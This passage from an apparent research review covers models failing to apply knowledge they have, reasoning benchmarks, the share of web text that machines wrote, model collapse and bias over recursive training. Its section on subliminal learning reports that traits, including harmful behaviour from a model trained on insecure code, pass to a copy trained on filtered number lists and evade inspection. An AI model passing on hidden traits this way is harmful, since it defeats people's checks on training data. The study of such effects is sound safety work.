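Some models clearly had the relevant fact but didn't apply it. In one of Wunderlich's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then recommended walking. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour on a larger scale in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and gave each one numbers that made it look like a calculation problem. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem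 and declined to make a plan in 54.8% of cases. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did so in 27.1%. In another 44.0%, it recognised the problem but carried out the request anyway.

Wu and colleagues then asked models about the underlying facts without the misleading task, and the models often knew them. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. But according to the abstract, this follow-up covered cases in which a model had already noticed the problem and complied anyway, so the model probably knew the fact. The result is weaker evidence about cases in which a model noticed nothing. The failure rates also don't apply to ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had failed on.

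A model can also fail to give a fact in one language that it can give in another. GPT-4.1 scored 12 points higher on Morocco in English than in Arabic, so some of its Arabic errors may have been of this kind. The errors that remained in English are more likely to reflect missing knowledge.

The two groups disagree about whether better instructions can help models apply knowledge they already have. Wu and colleagues report that short additions to the prompt substantially reduce the errors. Li and colleagues tried three such additions on four models, including an instruction to list the conditions that the goal requires, and only one of the 12 combinations produced a reliable improvement, of 4 points. With GPT-5.4, listing the conditions left correct answers almost unchanged where a requirement applied, and made the model overcautious in another 5% of the cases where none did. The different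 tests could explain the disagreement. Every request written by Wu and colleagues contains a problem, so an instruction that makes a model object to more requests of any kind will raise its score, whereas Li and colleagues' paired requests also penalise objections where no requirement applies.

It is also unclear why models favour walking. Tang (2026) suggests in *BrainBench* that their training data contains a lot of text in which walking is the sensible choice for a short trip. This fits with reporting bias, since few people would write that a car has to be at the car wash. But none of these studies trained a model on altered text to test the explanation, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media.

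### Have models caught up with people?

The best models have overtaken the human average on SimpleBench, a well-known test of everyday reasoning. It has 213 multiple-choice questions, each with six possible answers, about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human average of 83.7%. When the test was new, OpenAI's o1-preview was the top model with 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro had 76.4% on the SimpleBench leaderboard by November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 81.9% the following June. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary by the maker of a web browser, reports that on 8 September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had 86.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro had 86.5%.

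The human average comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, the margin of error is about 5 points in either direction, before allowing for differences between the nine people. A larger sample could therefore put people slightly ahead or further behind. The models' improvement since o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance. It could have come from larger models, better training text, more reasoning before each answer or several of these together, but the leaderboard scores can't show which.

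Scale alone helps with some kinds of reporting bias. Earlier research had repeatedly found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerated the bias in their training text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects and found that much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, could partly overcome this bias, although they too had learned only from text. On the car wash question, however, the preference for walking did not decline steadily with size among Li and colleagues' open-weight models, which ranged from 4 billion to about 120 billion weights.

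The evidence on reasoning before answering is mixed. In Wunderlich's test, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right 8 times out of 10 and the non-reasoning version was never right. But Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro was never right, while Sonar Pro was right 4 times. In Tang's test of 100 brainteasers, extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score by 3.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.0. It lowered scores in some categories, in one case by 26.7 points, but each category has only five questions, so one question is worth 20 points.

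The gain from a reasoning mode may look small partly because models also reason without one when prompted to. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page shows that the test's standard prompt tells models to think step by step. This could explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only slightly higher with its reasoning mode (46.4%) than without it (44.9%). Li and colleagues gave the same instruction to four models, and it changed the difference between their paired answers by at most about 1 point.

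### What images add

A photograph of a banana shows its colour even if nobody mentions it. *Event knowledge in large language models* cites research in which models trained on images and text overcame reporting bias about visual concepts better than models trained on text alone. But these models usually learn what an image shows from its caption, and people leave things out of captions too.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, identify four kinds of information that image captions tend to omit: where objects are in relation to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned images from the web, describe the relative position of things in the picture. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

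They then tested OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on LAION to match images with captions. The table compares a small model with one of the largest they tested.

| Skill | Small model | Large model | Random guessing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 30.6% | 26.0% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Counting | 43.4% | 60.0% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Absence | 11.5% | 13.2% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Before and after | 58.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 100% |

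Larger models improved much on only one of the four skills, counting, which is also the most common of the four in LAION captions. The models did worse than random guessing on absence because they tended to ignore the word "not". Training on more images gave similar results, and adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall.

Commercial models from 2024 did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on relative position and 97.0% on before and after, though only 64.7% on absence. The companies that make these models don't disclose the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from size or better captions.

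Kamath and colleagues also tested whether people would supply the missing information if asked. Different groups captioned the same 100 photographs. With the instructions from an older captioning project, 2 captions in 100 mentioned something absent and 2 mentioned what came before or after. With instructions that specifically requested these details, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. To see whether such captions would improve a model, the researchers further trained the image model LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of examples with the usual share of counting. They could not afford to collect enough captions to train a model from scratch, so how much the method would help a large model is unknown.

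## How much of the web is now written by machines?

Estimates of the share of web text written by language models range from a tenth to a half. They differ mainly because researchers counted different pages, and partly because AI-text detectors sometimes misjudge whether a model wrote a text.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which has the largest sample at 5.1 million pages, estimates that 23.6% of the pages in Common Crawl in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or revised. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of such text on only 10% of English pages a month earlier.

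Estimates for new pages are higher. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. In May 2026, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the digital marketing agency Graphite, put it at about half of new articles.

| Study | Pages counted | Machine-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 23.6% |
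| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, one per website, first half of 2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists, first quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |

### All pages and new pages

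The figures of 23.6% and 10% describe all the pages online, including many that people wrote before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The figures for new websites and articles describe only the pages being added.

The machine-generated share of all web pages can keep rising even when the machine-generated share of new pages is constant. Suppose people have written 1,000 pages, and publishers then add 200 pages a year, half of them machine-generated, and never delete any. The machine-generated share of all pages is 8% after one year, 14% after two, 19% after three and 22% after four, and it keeps approaching 50% without reaching it. Graphite's share for new pages has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while the share of all pages has kept rising.

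In this example, though, the stock rises more slowly each year, while the real stock has risen faster. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the machine-generated share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. A flat flow can't produce this unless something else changed. Publishers may have added pages faster or used models to rewrite old ones. Graphite also counted only articles and lists, so the share could still be rising among product pages and small business websites.

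Pew's two figures can be reconciled in a similar way. If 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release contain machine-generated text and older pages contain none, an overall share of 10% means that about 29% of all pages were published since then. This check is rough because the 35% applies only to pages with a publication date and may be wrong for the rest. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, and they aren't a random selection.

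The two studies of new pages also sampled them differently. Graphite included only pages with a publication date and code marking them as articles. Its sample therefore probably contains many pages that companies publish to attract search traffic, a common use of machine-generated text. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) points out that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl, so Graphite may also have missed many articles written by people. Dolezal and colleagues took one page from each website, which gives a dog-walking service as much weight as a national newspaper.

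### Correcting for detector errors

A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-generated pages that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged pages are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

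If a detector flags 10% of pages, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%, the true share is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01), or about 15%. Of every 1,000 pages, models wrote about 153 and people wrote 847. The detector flags 92 of the models' pages, misses 61, and wrongly flags 8 of the people's. The result depends heavily on the specificity. At 95% the true share would be 9%, and at 90% it would be zero, because false alarms would account for every flag.

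The flagged share and specificity in this example are close to Pew's, but the 60% sensitivity is an assumption. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release, presumably nearly all by mistake. Pew didn't correct its flagged share of 10% for the detector's errors, so that figure could well be too low.

Visokay and colleagues estimated both kinds of error. To estimate false alarms, they ran their detectors on Common Crawl snapshots from 2019 to 2021, when models had written very little of the web, and treated almost every flag as a mistake. Their main detector was the open version of Pangram, which Pew also used. They set it to flag 1% of human-written English text in a standard test, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have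 triggered them. A commercial version of Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, neither of which the open version flagged. This supports the assumption that the open version's flags were mistakes.

Machine-written pages that the detector misses are harder to count, because nobody has a list of the recent web pages that models wrote. The researchers instead used test collections of texts of known origin. The open version of Pangram caught 72% of the machine-generated texts in one English collection but only 36% in a collection covering other languages. They then estimated the true share of machine-written pages separately for each combination of language, text length, web address ending and number of links, and weighted the results to match Common Crawl as a whole.

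The margin of error for the 23.6% estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, is valid only if the assumptions about the detectors are correct. A rise in flags since 2022 could mean more machine-generated text or more false alarms. The main analysis lets the error rates change once, after 2021, and variations on it gave estimates of 22.3% to 24.2%. Assuming no change gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate change gradually, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. The second detector, Binoculars, was little help in deciding between these possibilities because it flagged only 8% to 13% of what Pangram flagged in recent snapshots, so the 23.6% estimate depends mostly on Pangram.

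The gap between the two studies is even wider for English pages alone. Visokay and colleagues flagged 32.8% of them and Pew flagged 10%, although both used the same detector on the same archive. One reason is that Visokay and colleagues left out the 42% of pages with too little main text. They estimate that without this step their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but all of it is higher. Pew also used a different cut-off for flagging a page. It seems to be stricter, since it produced fewer false alarms on old pages, and a stricter cut-off would also miss more machine-generated text.

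Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors, which it tested first. They flagged as AI-written fewer than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release, and missed fewer than 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with recent models. Graphite didn't test AI-generated articles that a person had edited, and detectors may miss more of those.

### Where the machine-generated text is

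Machine-generated text is most common on websites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six groups by PageRank, a score that is high for sites with links from many other well-linked sites. In the top group of about 900 sites, which includes those of Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained machine-generated text. The share was 27.5% in the bottom group, which holds 90% of all sites, many of them belonging to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Adjusting for language, length and address ending hardly changed the difference. The two lowest groups hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the increase in machine-generated text since December 2021.

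Both studies of the stock of pages found the same order among address endings, although their percentages are far apart.

| Address ending | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026, English only |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu (mostly American universities) | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov (American government) | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Pew's figures for .edu and .gov sites are so close to its usual rate of false alarms that the true shares could be near zero. Visokay and colleagues did correct for false alarms and still found some machine-generated text on these sites, which has clearly increased since early 2024.

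The machine-written share was 17.0% on pages with no English, about half the share on English pages. This figure is less certain, because only one detector scored these pages and the texts used to test it came from models released around 2023. Other versions of the analysis gave between 13.3% and 18.4%, still well below the share on English pages.

Wikipedia, one of the most linked-to sites, also contains machine-written text. For *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors to flag 1% of older articles. The same detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of new German, French and Italian ones. The flagged articles were usually of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy. Some smaller editions also contain many uncorrected machine translations.

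A corpus that favours well-linked sites should contain less machine-generated text than the web as a whole, but not much less. The top group has about 4% of the pages and 30% of the total PageRank. The figures from Visokay and colleagues imply that if a developer sampled pages in proportion to PageRank, roughly 16% to 21% would be machine-generated, compared with 24% if every page were equally likely to be sampled. Taking pages only from the top group would reduce the share to about 12%, but would discard nearly all small websites, where people still write most of the pages.

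Quality filters may not remove this text either, since those that select for an encyclopedic style could favour machine-generated pages. How such pages affect the models trained on them depends on more than their number.

### Tone, variety and accuracy

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web had changed in six ways that people often blame on AI. They collected new pages for 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, and compared each month's share of machine-generated text with six measurements of that month's pages. A correlation of 0 means no relationship. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed arising by chance, and the researchers treated values below 0.05 as significant.

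| Measurement | Correlation with machine-generated share | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Average similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Average similarity in style between pages | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| How far software could compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |

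Only the first two results were significant. New pages became more cheerful and more alike in meaning as machine-generated text spread. Anything else that changed steadily over those years would show a similar correlation, but a direct comparison also found that machine-generated pages were 33% more similar to one another than other pages were, and that their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. Part of this could come from the purpose of the pages, since marketing copy is cheerful whether a person or a machine writes it.

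The study doesn't establish that accuracy stayed the same. Fifty people checked claims from five pages each, which covers at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month. Only a very large change would show up in so small a sample. The result for style is also inconclusive. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 to be significant, so the test could miss a moderate trend. The measure was also crude, because it only counted the three-character sequences two pages shared. The test can't rule out that individual writing styles are disappearing, as 83% of the Americans surveyed by Dolezal and colleagues thought.

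Counting words and punctuation gives evidence that doesn't depend on a detector. Bestvater and colleagues did this for pages published after ChatGPT's release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Feature | Early 2023 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item in a list | 34.0 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| Words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry" | 11.9 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
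| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The overused words had doubled in frequency by early 2024 and have changed little since, while em dashes became common mainly after 2024. This may be because newer models write differently, or because writers have learned to delete words associated with chatbots. People could also have picked up some of these habits from reading machine-generated text. The counts therefore confirm that web writing has become more like the models' writing, but they can't show how many pages the models wrote.

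### Are people posting less?

Common Crawl covers few social media posts, and the main studies excluded very short texts, so their estimates are of little use for judging forums. Besides machine-written posts, another concern for forums is that people may stop writing there because a chatbot answers their questions in private.

The clearest decline is on Stack Overflow, a programming question-and-answer site that many developers have used to train language models. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reports, using the site's public database, that the number of new questions per month fell from a peak of 207,204 in March 2014 to 1,442 in July 2026. The true peak was probably higher because the database leaves out deleted questions.

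This decline began before ChatGPT. Annual questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, from 2.18 million to 1.34 million, and users had long complained about hostile moderators. The number then fell by another 92% in three years, to 108,981 in 2025. Hostile moderation was already a problem, so it can't easily explain why the decline became much steeper just after ChatGPT appeared.

After ChatGPT's release, easy programming questions declined faster than hard ones. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade 54,600 questions about Python, a programming language. The share of basic questions fell from 33% before the release to 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Rarer topics also became more frequent relative to common ones. An earlier analysis, described in Knowledge at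 Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, found that in the months after the release, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% while posts combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

These shares can hide the fact that people are also asking fewer hard questions in public, though the decline has been less steep than for easy ones. If the proportions for Python held across the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025.

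A related site for developers who work with the cryptocurrency network Ethereum declined almost as steeply, from 8,316 questions in 2022 to 873 in 2025. According to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026), the typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.4 to 12.8 hours. But the site's most experienced members had begun to leave earlier. Their share of accepted answers fell from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, so chatbots can't have caused that drop.

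Reddit shows no such collapse. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice communities, on subjects such as law and computer repair, with 90 hobby communities whose posts a chatbot could not easily replace. Between the six months from December 2021 and the same months a year later, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4%.

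Ibrahim and Zaki tested how misleading such comparisons can be by repeating theirs for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found differences as large as the effects other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT, because some kinds of community were already growing or shrinking faster than others. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after the release, but they had been falling at about that rate before. Drift of this size could explain an estimated decline of 8% or even 25%, but it could hardly explain Stack Overflow's 92%.

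Chatbots could also have kept Reddit's post counts up by writing posts themselves. Ibrahim and Zaki ran a detector on 274,411 posts and found that the machine-generated share had risen only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice groups than in hobby groups. That difference is too small to hide even the 8% decline that an earlier study had reported. This method cancels out any increase common to both kinds of group, so it doesn't measure how much of Reddit is machine-generated. The main comparison of post counts also ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots and most of Stack Overflow's decline was still to come.

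## What happens when models train on text written by other models?

Model collapse can occur when developers train each new model only on text written by the previous one. But people still write most web pages, and companies generate training text on purpose with good results. The harm depends largely on whether anyone checks the generated text and whether it replaces human writing or adds to it.

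### How rare content disappears

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) distinguishes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the improbable parts, or tails, of the original data. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

For example, suppose a simple model learns about a fair die from ten rolls, and takes each face's share of the rolls as its probability. The chance that a given face, such as six, never comes up is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. If that happens, the model gives six a probability of zero. If each later model learns only from ten rolls generated by the model before it, none of them can recover the six. The chance that at least one of the six faces is missing after the first ten rolls is 73%. Later rounds can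 lose more faces, and after fewer than 20 rounds on average only one is left.

More data delays the loss. With 100 rolls, a given face goes missing in the first round only about once in 80 million attempts. But a language has far more than six outcomes, and most of them are rare. If a fact appears on average once in a corpus of M documents, the chance that a new corpus of the same size lacks it is (1 − 1/M)ᴹ, which is about 37% for any large M. A larger corpus therefore confines the losses to rarer facts. Real language models also lose outcomes less easily than the die does, because they give some probability to sentences absent from their training data.

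Shumailov and colleagues call the problem with the die statistical approximation error, which comes from a limited sample and would vanish with unlimited data. They also describe two other sources of error. Functional expressivity error occurs when a model cannot represent the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may miss the best available model even with unlimited data. All three errors can build up from one round to the next.

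The researchers tested the language model OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, after training it further on Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on the output. When the training data included none of the original articles, later models predicted real text less accurately. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each round, the decline was minor. In one example, a ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

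The output became narrower, with later models mostly producing text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also produced some that the first model would never have written. The experiment used beam search to generate text, which may have made the narrowing worse because beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. Like greedy decoding, it discards less probable wording no matter how much data the model was trained on.

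### Keeping the human text

Shumailov and colleagues' mathematical results assume that each round of generated data replaces the data before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied that new text on the web is usually added to the old text. They trained series of small language models (9 million to 125 million weights) on simple children's stories. In one condition, each later model learned only from its predecessor's stories. In the other, it learned from the original stories plus those of every earlier model.

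When each round's generated stories replaced the earlier training data, error on unseen original stories rose every round at every model size. When they were added to the earlier data instead, error stayed level or fell. Adding stories also made the corpus larger, so the researchers tested a corpus that grew at the same rate but contained only generated stories. Error still rose, though more slowly than with replacement, so the benefit didn't come from size alone. However, the original stories were unusually simple and had been written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment compares an original corpus with imitations of it, not human text with model text.

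Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved the result for linear regression, a method that predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Each round generates T new data points by applying the latest fitted weights to the same inputs and adding fresh noise. With d inputs and noise of variance σ², the first model's expected error is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

After n rounds, the expected error is

replacement: E₁ × n

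accumulation: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Data from round i make up only 1/i of the corpus when they arrive, which shrinks the error they add to the fitted weights by a factor of i. The formula gives squared error, so their contribution to it shrinks by a factor of i². The table shows the error as a multiple of E₁.

| Rounds | Replacement | Growing corpus, generated data only | Accumulation |
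|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

By round 100, the original data make up only 1% of the accumulated corpus, so a small share of human text can be enough in this setting. But the proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that every round adds the same amount of data, and that each model trains on all the data accumulated so far.

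Limiting average error also doesn't keep rare content from disappearing. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with an image model trained on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

Accumulation describes the web better than replacement, since archives keep old crawls. But developers train on only a small selection of the accumulated text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that error seems to stabilise when models train on a sample of an accumulating corpus, though nobody had proved it. Text from before ChatGPT's release also can't cover newer subjects, such as the events of 2026, so a model's knowledge of them depends on how much people still write.

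### A dispute partly about definitions

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some count any rise in error as collapse, while others require error to grow without limit or rare content to disappear. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it reported collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

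The experiment with OPT-125m has a similar problem. In an earlier version, error rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which would not count as collapse if collapse requires error to grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic forms of collapse are unlikely under realistic conditions. Two of them, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, had also worked on the accumulation paper, so their conclusion is not an independent assessment of that paper.

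Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that total collapse would take far too long to matter. In the die example, the number of rounds before only one face remains grows roughly in proportion to the number of rolls, from fewer than 20 rounds with 10 rolls to about 1,800 with 1,000. Public text amounts to roughly a quadrillion tokens, so by this reasoning developers could train trillions of models before noticing. But the calculation covers only the last stage of collapse, and rare content can disappear in the first round. Schaeffer and colleagues expect such losses but say it is unclear how large they will be or how fast they will happen.

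Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, use yet another definition of collapse, in which larger training sets stop improving a model. They prove for a regression problem that even 1% of synthetic data can cause this. For example, suppose the right answer is 0, and 1% of the data come from a model that is wrong by 5 on average. As the data grow in the same proportions, the estimate settles at 0.05 instead of 0. More data cannot remove this error, but it may be small enough that the model is still useful.

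*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against relying on average error at all, because a developer trains only one line of models, and that line can lose all its diversity even if the average error across many hypothetical lines looks acceptable.

Later theory mostly supports keeping a source of original data. Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that simple models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or developers retain them. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a ratio of human to synthetic data above which training remains stable. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learned only from stable sources.

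The web contains text from many different models, but this mix may do little to preserve variety. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, tested this with GPT-2. When each model in a chain trained on the previous one's output, the share of word pairs that were distinct fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Drawing the same amount of text from several models instead of one helped only slightly when all the training text was synthetic, and made no difference when half of it was.

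Languages with little human text are probably most exposed. The Greenlandic Wikipedia, for example, had almost no articles by speakers of the language to dilute the errors. *Position* (2026), a different paper from the one by Schaeffer and colleagues, argues that generated text overwhelms a small body of real text more easily, and that communities with few resources have more reason to use generated text to fill the gap. Detectors may also remove genuine but unusual writing while leaving the generated text in.

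### Does bias grow from round to round?

The invented nurse corpus from earlier, in which 90% of sentences continue with "she", shows one way that bias can grow. If an ideal model generates text using its probabilities unchanged and the next model trains on that text, the share of "she" drifts at random, with no tendency to rise. But many systems first adjust the probabilities to favor likely words. At a temperature of 0.9, each round raises the odds of "she" to the power 1/0.9. The share rises from 90% to 92% after one round and to nearly 98% after five, even if every model learns the proportions in its training text perfectly.

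In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) measured such changes in a real model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. In the recursive condition, the model wrote new biographies, trained on them, and repeated the process five times, discarding the previous biographies each time.

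The model generated the biographies in two ways. In the seeded version, it received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and continued it, so on average it wrote only about half of each text. In the few-shot version, it saw three human biographies as examples and wrote a complete new one. A control model trained repeatedly on the original human biographies.

To measure bias, the researchers gave each model human-written biographies it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the person's profession and one alternative, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women from its accuracy on men. They took the root mean square of the 28 differences, a kind of average in which gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. The table shows this average gap in percentage points and each model's score on the MMLU knowledge test, where guessing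 gives 25%.

| Further rounds | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human text only: gap | Human text only: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 11.3 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
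| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 | not reported | not reported |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before quality falls. The first seeded round fits this well, as the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely moved. But the gap then hardly changed for two rounds while the score fell by more than 6 points, and the largest rise in bias came after that. In the few-shot version, the gap peaked after two rounds, then shrank as the model came closer to guessing. A small gap can therefore mean that a model has become equally bad at recognising men's and women's professions.

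The control's gap never rose above its starting value, so the growth in bias in the other conditions probably came from the generated text. But the control's MMLU score fell almost as far as the seeded model's, which suggests that much of that decline came from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies. MMLU is therefore a poor measure of collapse in this experiment. The models also got better at predicting text, but the researchers measured this on each round's own training text, which may have become easier to predict, so the improvement doesn't show that quality held up.

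A second design gives clearer evidence that bias can rise without a loss of general ability. Every round restarted from the same initial model, and only the training text changed. After one seeded round, the gap was 17.5 points and the MMLU score was unchanged. Over the next four rounds, the gap moved between 14.2 and 18.3 points without a steady trend, so this design gives little evidence that bias keeps building up.

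Results varied widely by profession. In the recursive seeded condition, the model recognised female nurses better than male ones, and the gap grew from 9 to 43 points over five rounds. The gap in favour of male physicians went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 in three successive rounds, which looks more like noise than a trend. The tables give no margins of error. Results from a model with half a billion weights, trained on about two million tokens of English biographies, also can't show how a commercial model would respond to training on a mixture of web pages.

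### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Generated text can carry information that a reader would not notice. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before this training.

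Harmful traits also passed between models. The researchers trained a model on insecure program code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then had it generate numbers and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of the original model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, while copies trained on numbers from ordinary models did so less than 1% of the time.

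The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same base model. This suggests the numbers did not carry a hidden meaning that every model could learn. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation: if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the first model's output cannot move the second model away from the first, whatever the output is about. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt, without training on them, did not pass on the trait.

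In a follow-up, *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced most of the transfer to a small number of tokens where models with different preferences would have chosen differently. Leaving these tokens out of training largely removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. Web text from many unrelated models therefore seems unlikely to pass on traits this way. The risk is greater when a company trains one model on the output of another built from the same base model, because checking the text for unwanted content may not reveal the trait.

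### Synthetic data on purpose

Developers who generate training text deliberately can choose what to ask for and discard bad results. They can also start from real documents, as the Olmo 3 team did with Reddit threads. When a model rewrites a document, the form changes, but the document still supplies information from outside the model.

Whether a model rephrases existing text or writes from scratch seems to matter. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that rephrased web text could substantially improve models when mixed with natural text. Textbook-style passages written from scratch often made results worse, even when most of the mixture was natural text. The study covers a single round of training, so it doesn't show what would happen if another model then trained on the first one's output.

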